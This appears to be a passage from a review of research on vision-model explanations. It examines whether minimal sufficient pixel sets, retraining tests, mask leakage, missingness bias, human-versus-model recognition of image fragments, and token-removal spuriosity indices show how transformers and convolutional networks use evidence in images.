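Selecting patches can by itself produce a confident answer. Suppose a simplified classifier decides between "gibbon" and "not gibbon" by adding up one score per patch. In the butterfly photograph, the scores vary randomly around an average of −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.5. All 196 patches together score −9.8, which gives "gibbon" a confidence of about 0.00006. But the ten highest-scoring patches average almost 1 each, so they score nearly +10 when shown alone. The confidence then rises above 0.9999, even though nothing in the photograph looks like a gibbon, because the search has removed the evidence against one.

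This is only an illustration, because a real network has 999 other labels to reject and its patches interact. But Carter and colleagues' networks show signs of the same effect. Their average confidence was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher on the selected 5% of a CIFAR-10 image than on the whole image. The search apparently removed some evidence against the predicted label along with the irrelevant pixels.

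Chefer and colleagues compare the search to an adversarial attack, which alters an image to make a network mislabel it. Carter and colleagues had rejected this comparison because their search leaves the visible pixels unmodified. However, it replaces all the other pixels with a flat colour, and it uses the network's gradient to choose which ones to replace.

The demonstration is small and covers only one kind of search. A search over 49 large patches has far fewer combinations to try and might not find any that the model labels "gibbon". More importantly, Chefer and colleagues do not report how many pixels each label needed. If "lycaenid" took 3% of the image and "gibbon" took 15%, a *small* set would still be informative.

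### Training new networks on the selected pixels

Carter and colleagues had already answered part of this objection with an experiment. In every CIFAR-10 training and test image, they kept the 5% of pixels that a search had ranked highest and set the rest to zero. On ImageNet they kept 10%. They then trained new networks on these reduced images alone. If the selected pixels were useful only to the first network, a new network should learn little from them. For comparison, they also trained networks on randomly chosen pixels.

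| Dataset and network | Full images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Each column gives the test accuracy of networks trained and tested on the same kind of image. On CIFAR-10, the new networks lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real regularities of the data, which carry over from training to test images.

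On ImageNet, the selected pixels have a much smaller advantage over random ones, about 7 points for Inception v3 and 10 for ResNet50. Inception v3's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels, was slightly lower on selected pixels (83.7%) than on random ones (85.4%). This is probably because the search kept evidence only for the label the original network had predicted. When that label was wrong, the selected pixels offered little support for the right one.

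Carter and colleagues point out that networks trained on selected pixels may also rely on different features from networks trained normally. When they tested theirs on complete CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell to about 21% for the two ResNets and 42% for VGG16. They note that complete images are unfamiliar to these networks.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that retraining fits a network to whatever useful information remains in the reduced images, including information the original network ignored. They therefore propose freezing the original network and retraining only its last step, which turns the final features into class scores. The adapted network can use only features the original already computes. This method is also about 100 times faster, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. They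 designed the test for heat maps, but it would also suit sufficient sets.

### How a mask can give away the label

The positions of the remaining pixels could also explain the CIFAR-10 results. A reduced image shows these positions as well as the pixels' colours, and a search that works towards a label can leave traces of that label in the positions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and the pixels that a heat-map method marks as important are hidden. A new network can get every answer right just from the side the hole is on.

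They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the image after filling, $C$ is its class, and $M$ is the mask, the pattern of visible and hidden positions. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which researchers want to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the filled image. With a flat fill such as zero, a network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and barely reduces the second.

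Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks from common heat-map methods, without any pixel colours. With the most revealing masks, the network labelled almost 80% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that received the full images.

The masks in the retraining experiment had more than enough capacity to encode a label. There are about 2<sup>288</sup> ways to keep 51 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, and ten different masks would be enough to encode the ten classes. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the label that the first network predicted, not for the true label, so the search could not add hints about the right answer to a misclassified image. But the predicted label is right in 92% to 95% of cases, so a new network that learned to read it from the mask would be as accurate as the first network.

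Their results for mixed pairs of networks fit this suspicion:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels, and hardly at all on which network trained on them. ResNet20 reaches 94.9% when it trains on the pixels ResNet18 selected, but only 92.5% when it trains on complete images. Removing 95% of every image should not make ResNet20 a better classifier, so the selected pixels probably encode ResNet18's predictions, and ResNet20 learned to decode them.

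Carter and colleagues interpret the same numbers as evidence that the pixels hold signals any architecture can use. Both readings may be partly right, because the information that determines the prediction could be in the pixels' colours, their positions or both. A network trained on the masks alone would help to separate these possibilities, but Carter and colleagues did not train one.

The results for random pixels do not have this problem. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses masks chosen without regard to the image or its class in its tests, and explains that such masks cannot reveal the class. The 64.5% for Inception v3 is therefore clean evidence that a random tenth of an ImageNet photograph's pixels usually contains enough to name the object. Some of the further 7 points gained by selecting pixels may come from leakage.

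### Filling the gaps so that the mask disappears

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the mask harder to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, is the one Trędowicz and colleagues used to fill hidden pixels when testing SEAMS masks. It sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are also hidden, the method solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the filled areas by their smoothness.

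The resulting test for heat maps is called ROAD (Remove and Debias). Rong and colleagues ranked eight heat-map methods twice, first removing the most important pixels first and then removing the least important first. With a flat fill and retrained networks, the two rankings were uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. Researchers still use ROAD to test heat maps, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

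ROAD's fill is a problem for testing sufficient sets because it hides the mask by restoring part of the picture. This is why a random tenth of the pixels did so well in the SEAMS tests. A flat fill avoids restoring the picture, but it leaves the mask visible.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) describes an ideal fill, which draws the hidden pixels from the distribution of real images that share the visible ones. The filled images would look exactly like real ones, so a network could not tell which pixels were original. This argument assumes that the visible positions are fixed in advance. A search instead chooses them based on the image, and that choice can make the filled images differ from real ones. For example, if the search always kept the brightest patches, the filled images would be brighter on average than real photographs.

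### Showing the pixels to other networks

New networks can learn from the selected pixels, but networks already trained on complete images mostly cannot use them. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, accuracy was 94.8% for the network that selected the pixels and between 26% and 29% for three others.

Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the label, and that each network learns its own selection of them. This would explain why pixels that are sufficient for one network are useless to another. But the result also fits the objection by Chefer and colleagues. If a search exploits one network's peculiar responses to isolated pixels, those pixels should fail on other networks too, whether or not the first network uses them in complete images. If pixels found by searching for a random label, such as "gibbon", worked on a second network about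 as often as "butterfly" pixels did, successful transfer would not be evidence that the first network uses the pixels in complete images either.

SEAMS masks, which are smoother and come with an interpolated fill, transfer much better. To test whether their masks depend on what a network has learned, Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers and repeated the search on 100 images. The old and new masks overlapped in only 4% of their combined area, so the search does not simply trace edges in the photograph.

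The masks of two trained networks, a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt, overlap by about 13%, three times as much as those of a trained network and its randomised copy. But the pixel-by-pixel correlation is almost the same, at 0.27 to 0.33 between the two trained networks and 0.28 between the trained network and its copy. The masks clearly depend on the network's weights, but this doesn't show that they mark the evidence the network uses in a complete image.

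### When the hidden part changes the prediction

The fill can also affect the label directly, without any retraining. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, called missingness bias, on 10,000 ImageNet images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels by painting them black for a ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for a small ViT (ViT-S). Both networks were trained with only random crops and flips, so heavier augmentation cannot explain the difference between them.

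When the researchers blacked out a random half of each image, the ResNet-50 far too often gave labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable descriptions of a grid of black squares. With only a quarter of the image removed, its new labels were already mostly unrelated to the original ones, even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. The ViT-S usually gave the same label or a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

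Changing the fill colour did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel, with similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove all the information, and the researchers could still roughly recognise completely blurred images.

Because of this bias, it may not matter which pixels are removed. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that ranks parts of an image by hiding many random combinations of them. They removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for a network, and compared the effect with removing the patches it ranked highest for a second copy of the network, those it ranked highest for the other architecture, or random patches. For the ResNet-50, all four choices changed the label about equally often, so the black squares apparently mattered more than what they covered.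 For the ViT-S with dropped tokens, removing the patches ranked for that network had the largest effect, removing those ranked for its second copy had the next largest, and the other two choices had little effect.

Dropping tokens helps because the transformer receives no false content and each remaining token keeps its position embedding. The architecture also helps, since a ViT-S with black patches showed much less bias than the ResNet-50, though more than a ViT-S with dropped tokens. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches missing, the ResNet-50 lost most of its bias and the ViT-S hardly changed, which suggests the ViT-S could already handle missing tokens.

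This evidence is less reassuring for a sufficient set of ten patches. Kang and colleagues rely on it to drop a single token, but keeping only ten patches means dropping 186. An ordinary ViT may respond badly to such a short sequence even if the ten patches contain all the information it needs.

The experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. Briefly training their ViT on partial images roughly tripled its accuracy when a random 22% of the tokens were visible. The partial images already contained enough information for this higher accuracy, so much of the original failure came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost evidence.

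Transformers with black patches can also have a strong bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a base-sized ViT to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out other parts of a scan, the network tended to answer "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each label:

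$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{labels on masked images} \,\big\|\, \text{labels on full images}\big)$$

The measure is zero if the overall proportions of predicted labels stay the same. If a network divides full images evenly between two labels but assigns one of them to 90% of the masked images, the value is 0.37. The measure detects a shift towards particular labels, but it misses errors that leave the proportions unchanged.

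The bias generally grew with the share of the image that was missing, which is a concern for searches that hide 95%. Sridhar and colleagues reduced it with little computation by leaving the network unchanged and passing its class scores $z$ through a linear correction, $Wz + b$, fitted so that masked images get the same labels as the full ones. Separate corrections for different shares of missing patches worked better than a single one.

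The authors conclude that the bias is often superficial, since such a simple correction reduces it. That conclusion is less certain for ImageNet, where a full correction for 1,000 classes has about a million parameters and could overfit. The correction also creates a slightly different classifier, so pixels that are sufficient for the corrected network may not be sufficient for the original.

For most photographs, missingness bias should make sufficient sets look too large, because the visible pixels have to outweigh the fill's bias towards other labels. When the fill biases the model towards the image's own label, sufficient sets look too small. A few pixels may appear to be enough for "crossword puzzle" or "healthy" when much of the model's confidence comes from the black area.

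### Testing the pixels in the complete image

A more direct test removes the selected pixels and leaves the rest of the photograph visible. Trędowicz and colleagues ran this test and the reverse on ViT-B/16, using ROAD's method to fill in the missing pixels. For the removal test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and averaged the model's confidence as the share removed grew from 10% to 90%. For the reverse, they kept only the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels.

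| Method that ranked the pixels | Confidence from the top 10% alone | Average confidence as top pixels are removed |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 39.7% |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Of the three methods, only SEAMS searches directly for a sufficient set, and its pixels work by far the best when shown alone. But removing them harms the prediction less than removing the pixels chosen by iGOS++ or by LeGrad, another heat-map method. The pixels that are sufficient alone are evidently not always the ones whose removal harms the prediction most. Part of the difference is technical, because a SEAMS mask covers so little of the image that it hardly ranks the remaining pixels.

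Repeated evidence probably explains another part. In fourteen photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tended to mark only one or a few of them. A single strawberry is enough for the label, so removing the marked one would change little, and the mask doesn't show whether the network also used the others.

Carter and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in Inception v3. The pixels the network was most sensitive to were often among the first their search discarded. This can happen because sensitivity and sufficiency are different properties, but it is a reason not to assume that the final set shows which pixels mattered in the full image.

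Trędowicz and colleagues also slightly altered only the top 5% of the pixels. They designed the changes to mislead ViT-B/16, and changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 flipped the label in 85% of cases. The model therefore does respond to these pixels in the full image. However, pixels chosen by other methods worked at least as well, and such an attack can add evidence for a new label without removing the evidence for the old one.

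### What a sound claim needs

Kelly and colleagues describe minimal sufficient sets as a measure of a model's "concentration", the pixels that capture the essence of an image for that model. Their data show that different models have different sets when ReX searches with a zero fill. To say more about how the models treat complete photographs, a study would need four controls:

1. **Several baselines.** A set that keeps its label with zeros, the average colour, a blurred copy and dropped tokens is unlikely to owe the label to any one of them. A single fill is not enough, as the SEAMS tests showed when grey replaced the blur.
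2. **Random labels.** The same search should also look for labels that the network rejected, and the study should report the size of every set. If the true label needs far fewer pixels than the false ones, its small set reflects something about the image. If the sizes are similar, it mostly reflects the power of the search. The network's second choice makes a harder test than a random label, because the image may contain real evidence for it.
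3. **Random sets of equal size.** These show how much the selection adds to what any similar amount of the image would give. The arrangement has to match as well as the size, since scattered pixels did far better than a central block in the SEAMS tests.
4. **All the sufficient sets that a search can find.** In the invented example of the dog on the lawn, a study that reports only the head would miss the collar, and one that reports only the collar would make the network look as if it ignored the dog. Researchers can hide each set they find and search again until no sufficient set turns up. They should then hide all the sets at once in the complete image. If the label survives, the network has other evidence that the search missed.

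## Can people recognise the fragments that suffice for a model?

The charge of overinterpretation depends on what people can make of the selected pixels, so Carter and colleagues tested people as well as networks.

### Four volunteers and 100 small pictures

The researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that their networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. For each image, one of three networks ranked the pixels by backward selection, and the researchers kept the top 5%, 30% or 50% and masked the rest. Four volunteers then assigned each masked image to one of the ten classes, without practice examples. They saw all the 5% versions first, then the 30%, then the 50%.

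| Visible pixels | Human accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (51 pixels) | 19.2% | 4.8 |
| 30% (307 pixels) | 40.0% | 2.5 |
| 50% (512 pixels) | 68.2% | 3.6 |

People label about 94% of complete images correctly, according to an earlier, separate test. The volunteers scored above the 10% expected from guessing, so they did get some information from 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues suggest that it was colour, since blue pixels hint at sky and therefore at an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. The networks that selected the pixels label 92% to 95% of these 51-pixel images correctly.

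Four volunteers are enough to show that a gap this large exists, but their results don't explain it. The search chose the pixels for one particular network, and even a second network of the same design got only about a quarter of such images right, as described earlier. The volunteers were not far behind that second network, although the comparison is rough because the human test used earlier versions of the networks and only images that they classified with confidence. Much of the gap between people and the first network probably reflects how closely the pixels fit that network, rather than an ability that networks share and people lack.

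The volunteers also never saw randomly chosen pixels, so nobody knows whether the network's selection made the pictures harder to recognise than a random 5% would have. The pictures were also tiny, and 5% of a standard ImageNet image contains 49 times as many pixels as 5% of one of them. Carter and colleagues ran no human test on ImageNet and rely instead on printed examples that look meaningless.

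Human accuracy rose steadily with the number of pixels (R² = 0.94), and the researchers infer that a model with larger sufficient sets overinterprets less. The test supports this only weakly, because people would do better when they see more of the same image under almost any way of choosing pixels. The test also does not compare models with large and small sufficient sets.

### The smallest pictures that people can recognise

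People can also recognise an object from very little, provided that it comes in one piece. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest such pieces. They made slightly reduced versions of a photograph by cropping it or lowering its resolution, then did the same to each version in which people could still name the object. They stopped at a *minimal recognisable image*, in which at least half of the viewers could name the object, although fewer than half could name it in any of the image's five reduced versions.

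A minimal image is close to a minimal sufficient set for people. The criterion is the share of viewers who name the object correctly, rather than a network's confidence. As with networks, one object can have many such sets. Slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, report an average of 16.9 minimal images per object class, from tests with over 15,000 people.

People's recognition fell abruptly when minimal images were reduced slightly. In one example from the slides, 93% of viewers recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised the reduced version. In two others, the rate fell from 79% to zero and from 88% to 14%. This drop, called the *recognition gap*, averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time on the same crops, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Ullman and colleagues also found that the models could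 not learn to recognise minimal images as well as people do. They concluded that human vision uses features that the models lacked and that are critical for recognition.

But these crops were selected using people's responses, just as the CIFAR-10 pixels were selected using networks. By definition, human recognition crossed 50% between a minimal image and its reduced versions. A model's recognition did not have to change at the same point, and it could drop just as abruptly at some other crop. The selection does not explain why human recognition fell by an average of 71 percentage points, since a fall from 55% to 45% would also have qualified.

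Later work found the same pattern in video. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, cropped 36 first-person kitchen videos step by step and tested over 3,000 people and the model Side4Video. Half of the videos were easy for another action-recognition model and half were hard. Human accuracy dropped sharply once the crops were smaller than the minimal ones, often when a crop lost the hand or the object it was handling. The model's accuracy declined more gradually, and it relied more on the surrounding kitchen. Its confidence sometimes rose as the crop shrank, much as the CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on 5% of an image than on all of it. Human performance again determined which crops counted as minimal, so the same objection applies to the difference in steepness.

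### When most of the object is covered

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) distorts ImageNet photographs in six ways. Two of these cover most of the object, and neither people nor models choose which parts stay visible. "Stickers" are small square patches from other photographs, pasted at random positions. "Geometric shapes" are overlapping squares, circles and stars. At the mildest of five levels, the stickers cover 66% of the object and the shapes 62%. At the strongest, each covers more than 90%.

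Nineteen students each saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 classes, so guessing would give about 6%. The researchers ran 58 vision models on the same task, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models from 2024. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels for some of them:

| | Stickers | Geometric shapes |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-Giant | 53.4% | 81.0% |
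| BEiT-v2 Large | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| EVA-02 Large | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 54.2% |
| Best person | 35.7% | 40.4% |
| Average person | 29.1% | 34.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 20.8% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.6% | 42.4% |
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 21.2% |

The best transformers clearly beat people at recognising partly covered objects. This result is stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 test because nobody chose the visible parts to suit a network. However, the comparison relies on few people. Each student worked on two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one, and "best person" means the best of those six or so.

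Li and colleagues suggest that masked-image pretraining may explain the models' advantage. The EVA models fit this idea, and their sufficient sets were also among the smallest in the ReX comparison. BEiT-v2, which also learned from masked images, fits it only in part. It does well with stickers but scores only 11.8% with the geometric shapes, far below an average person, so practice with missing patches evidently does not prepare a model for every kind of covering. Li and colleagues also suspect that models use the background visible around the stickers, but they did not test this.

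To find out whether models and people fail on the same pictures, the researchers calculated an *error consistency*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Suppose a person gets 30% of the pictures right and a model gets 50%. By chance, they would both be right on 15% and both wrong on 35%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. If they agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.4. Across all six distortions, the measured $\kappa$ ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

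Li and colleagues conclude that the best models use different strategies from people. That is plausible, but only one person saw each picture, so we can't tell from the data how consistent two people would be with each other. If two people reached only 0.5, a model that reached 0.4 with people would be close to the human level.

### When only pieces of the outline remain

People easily outperform models when the fragments show only shape. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) removed the backgrounds from photographs of everyday objects and reduced each object to fragments of its outline, either dots or short line segments that followed the contour. The fullest version had as many fragments as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that number.

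Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and chose one of twelve categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to models in two ways. Some models used their original ImageNet labels, which the researchers translated into the twelve categories. In the second test, each model got a new last step, trained on 120 similar fragmented pictures. These are the accuracies on the curves that the researchers fitted to the results for people and for models that others had already trained:

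| Fragments shown | People | Models with original labels | Models with a new last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Guessing gives 8% accuracy, so the average model with its original labels performed close to chance. Even after the extra training, it was much less accurate than people when more of the outline was visible. GPT-4o, which had no such training, came close to human accuracy.

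Across the 1,038 models that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested, including many they trained themselves, the number of training images predicted performance well (a correlation of 0.81). Whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network mattered much less. People did better with line segments than with dots, because segments show which way the contour runs. Models also did better with segments, and the advantage was larger in models trained on more images. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore argue that networks can learn to join up contours from data without special design.

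These results are consistent with those for stickers. The gaps between stickers still show patches of fur or feathers in their real colours, and many networks rely heavily on such texture, which an outline lacks. Whether people or networks do better therefore depends on what kind of evidence remains in the image, as well as how much.

*GestaltBench* (2026) found a similar split among newer models that combine vision and language. Its pictures require viewers to combine local cues into a whole, and the viewers answer in their own words. In one family of tasks, people named 89% of the targets and the best model named 18%. In another, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%. When two people and three models answered the same 60 questions, the people averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. Two people are a very small sample, but they averaged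 about 22 more correct answers than the best of the three models. Near-human results like GPT-4o's on outlines evidently do not extend to every task that requires combining parts.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The choice of fragments matters most. A fair test would show people and models three kinds of fragments of equal size: some that suffice for people, some that suffice for the model, and some chosen at random. If people and models each did well only on their own fragments, they would differ in what they need. If people also recognised most of the model's fragments, it would be wrong to say that the model overinterprets those images. A machine can search for crops as thoroughly as people can, and a follow-up to the work on minimal images did this, looking for "fragile recognition images". The fragments should also have the same form, since recognising an image from 51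 scattered pixels is very different from recognising it from a square crop of about the same size.

Fragments are unfamiliar to a network trained on complete photographs, and a little training on them can greatly change its result. In the *LAION-C* study, a large ViT's accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4% after training on the same distortions, so the pictures contained far more usable information than the people, or the model before this training, had extracted. People might also improve with practice, but the students warmed up on different distortions so that they could not adapt to the ones being tested. A study that compares people with models should therefore train both or neither.

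The order in which people see images can help them in a similar way. In the CIFAR-10 test, the volunteers saw each image three times, with more pixels each time, so memory may have raised their scores at 30% and 50%, though not at 5%. Lonnqvist and colleagues also went from sparse to full pictures, and tested ten more people to check for this kind of learning.

People and models also have to answer in the same format and be scored the same way. Choosing among ten labels is easier than choosing among 1,000, and naming an object freely is a different task. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), which tests recognition of objects in composite pictures with competing content, gave people and models the same images and ten options. A Gemini model scored above the human raters and a GPT model below them, but the instructions differed, and the human score averaged several raters per image while each model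 answered once. Viewing time is harder to match, because no number of milliseconds corresponds to one run of a network. Researchers can at least vary it and report whether people's results change.

### Do models and people value the same regions?

A model could recognise as many fragments as people do and still rely on different parts of the object. To compare the parts directly, researchers usually use data from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of ImageNet photographs that help to identify the object. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), players mostly mark the object rather than its surroundings, and favour its front or face.

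*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared these maps with heat maps of what matters to a network. For each image, the researchers ranked the regions by importance to people and by importance to the network, and correlated the two rankings. They divided the average correlation by how well people agree with each other, so a score of 1 means the network agrees with people as much as another person would.

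Among the ordinary networks with the best combinations of accuracy and agreement, higher ImageNet accuracy came with lower agreement. *Sparks of Explainability* reports the same trade-off after shrinking the networks' heat maps by a factor of 16, so the maps' fine detail does not explain it.

This trade-off can be avoided, however. When the 2022 team added a penalty for disagreeing with the human maps during training, a VGG16, a ResNet50, an EfficientNet and a ViT all became more accurate and more similar to people. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) had already found this for a ResNet-50 with an added attention module. When the network was trained only to recognise objects, its features explained 63% of the variation in the human maps. Including the maps in training raised this to 88% and also improved accuracy. A network can therefore be highly accurate while using the regions people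 find useful, but training for accuracy alone does not specifically reward it for preferring them.

This research measures importance in the complete image, so we cannot tell from it whether sufficient sets now overlap less with the regions people use. If a network needs only one eye to recognise a dog, its sufficient set would match a human map of the whole face poorly, even though a person might also recognise the dog from that eye. The players' marks are similarly limited, because they record which regions people consider useful, not whether people could recognise the object from those regions alone.

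Kelly and colleagues had no human maps for the images in their ReX study, and discuss one photograph instead. ImageNet labels it "grey fox", but the best model from each of the five families labels it "hyena". For people, one of the clearest signs of a grey fox is its tail, which has a black stripe and a black tip. The models' sufficient sets lie around the middle and rear of the body, and none includes the tail. Kelly and colleagues take this to illustrate that models often use different features from people.

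The photograph is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. ReX searched for pixels that keep the label "hyena", and a fox's tail is evidence against that label, so a successful search would tend to leave it out. The models may have used the tail in the complete photograph but given the body more weight. Hiding the tail and measuring the change in confidence in "grey fox" would show whether the tail affects their output at all.

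## Do transformers decide from the object or from shortcuts such as the background?

The pixels that kept the label "hyena" at least lay on the animal. A network can also take its evidence from the surroundings, and that evidence can cover a small or a large part of the picture. This gives four cases:

| | On the object (core) | Off the object (non-core) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small area** | A beak that identifies a bird | A ruler that identifies a cancer |
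| **Large area** | The whole outline of a greyhound | A snowfield that identifies a husky |

The size of the evidence can't show whether a model uses a shortcut. A bird's beak is a sound reason for the label despite being small, while a large snowfield is a shortcut for "husky" because the model would no longer give that label to a husky on a beach. The size of a sufficient set of patches is even less informative, because a snowfield looks much the same everywhere. If ten patches of snow are enough for "husky", a search will return 5% of the image, even though snow fills half of it.

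### Sufficient pixels at the border

In several photographs, the pixels that are enough for Inception v3 to make a confident prediction lie mostly outside the object. For a pizza, Carter and colleagues found them concentrated on the shape of the plate and on the table behind it. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign they were in the sky. Across a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the labelled objects are often near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

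The search may have produced part of this border pattern, because it was the gradient version, which also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. Pixels near the border can also belong to the object. ImageNet's annotators drew a box around the object in each validation image, and Kang and colleagues found that this box covers more than 160 of the 196 patches in 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 images, or more than a fifth. Counting the sufficient pixels inside and outside the boxes would show how much of the border pattern is background, but not whether the network uses those pixels when the object is visible.

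### Removing one token at a time

Kang and colleagues start from the complete image instead. They remove one of a ViT's 196 tokens, run the network on the other 195, and record how far the confidence in the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the confidence on the full image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without token $k$. After doing this for every token, they compare the influence of the tokens outside the object's box with that of the tokens inside it. The *average token spuriosity index* (A-TSI) compares the averages, and the *maximum token spuriosity index* (M-TSI) compares the largest values:

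$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box have more influence than those inside. Suppose the box around a bird contains 40 tokens, with an average influence of 0.002 and a largest influence of 0.04. The 156 tokens outside average only 0.0005, but one of them shows a watermark and has an influence of 0.06. The A-TSI is then 0.25, well below 1, even though the watermark raises the M-TSI to 1.5. Kang and colleagues found ImageNet photographs in which the most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

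The table compares three ViT-B/16 networks that were trained differently. One learned from labels throughout, another learned without labels using DINO, and the third used a masked autoencoder (MAE), a form of masked-image pretraining. The values are averages over the 26,317 images that all three networks labelled correctly, excluding those whose box covers more than 160 tokens.

| Index | Tokens in the box | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
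|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-TSI | All sizes | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | 1–40 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| A-TSI | 121–160 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| M-TSI | All sizes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| M-TSI | 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

All the averages are below 1, so on these images the object usually matters more than its surroundings. DINO has by far the lowest values, which shows that training can change the relative influence of object and background even when the architecture stays the same. Kang and colleagues suspect that a DINO network picks up mainly robust features because it learns from a copy of itself. MAE's overall values are the highest, but they are close to the supervised network's, so these results don't show that masked-image pretraining in general makes a ViT rely more on the background.

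The M-TSI is biased against small objects. If influence varied at random over the image, the most influential token would be outside a 20-token box 90% of the time, but outside a 140-token box only 29% of the time. This may account for much of the difference between small and large objects in the table. The A-TSI changes in the opposite direction, probably because a large box includes many tokens of little importance.

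Space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls have the three highest class averages of M-TSI for all three networks, between 2.56 and 4.99. A ping-pong ball may take up a single token, and a network that can't make it out may infer it from the rest of the scene, which is a real dependence on context. The space bar is a less clear case because it is surrounded by a keyboard, and ImageNet has a separate class for typewriter keyboards with nearly identical photographs. The boxes are also drawn inconsistently, around a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and around the whole field in another. Replacing boxes with exact object outlines usually changed a score by less than 0.05, but an outline drawn around the wrong thing would have the same problem. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the indices against known shortcuts.

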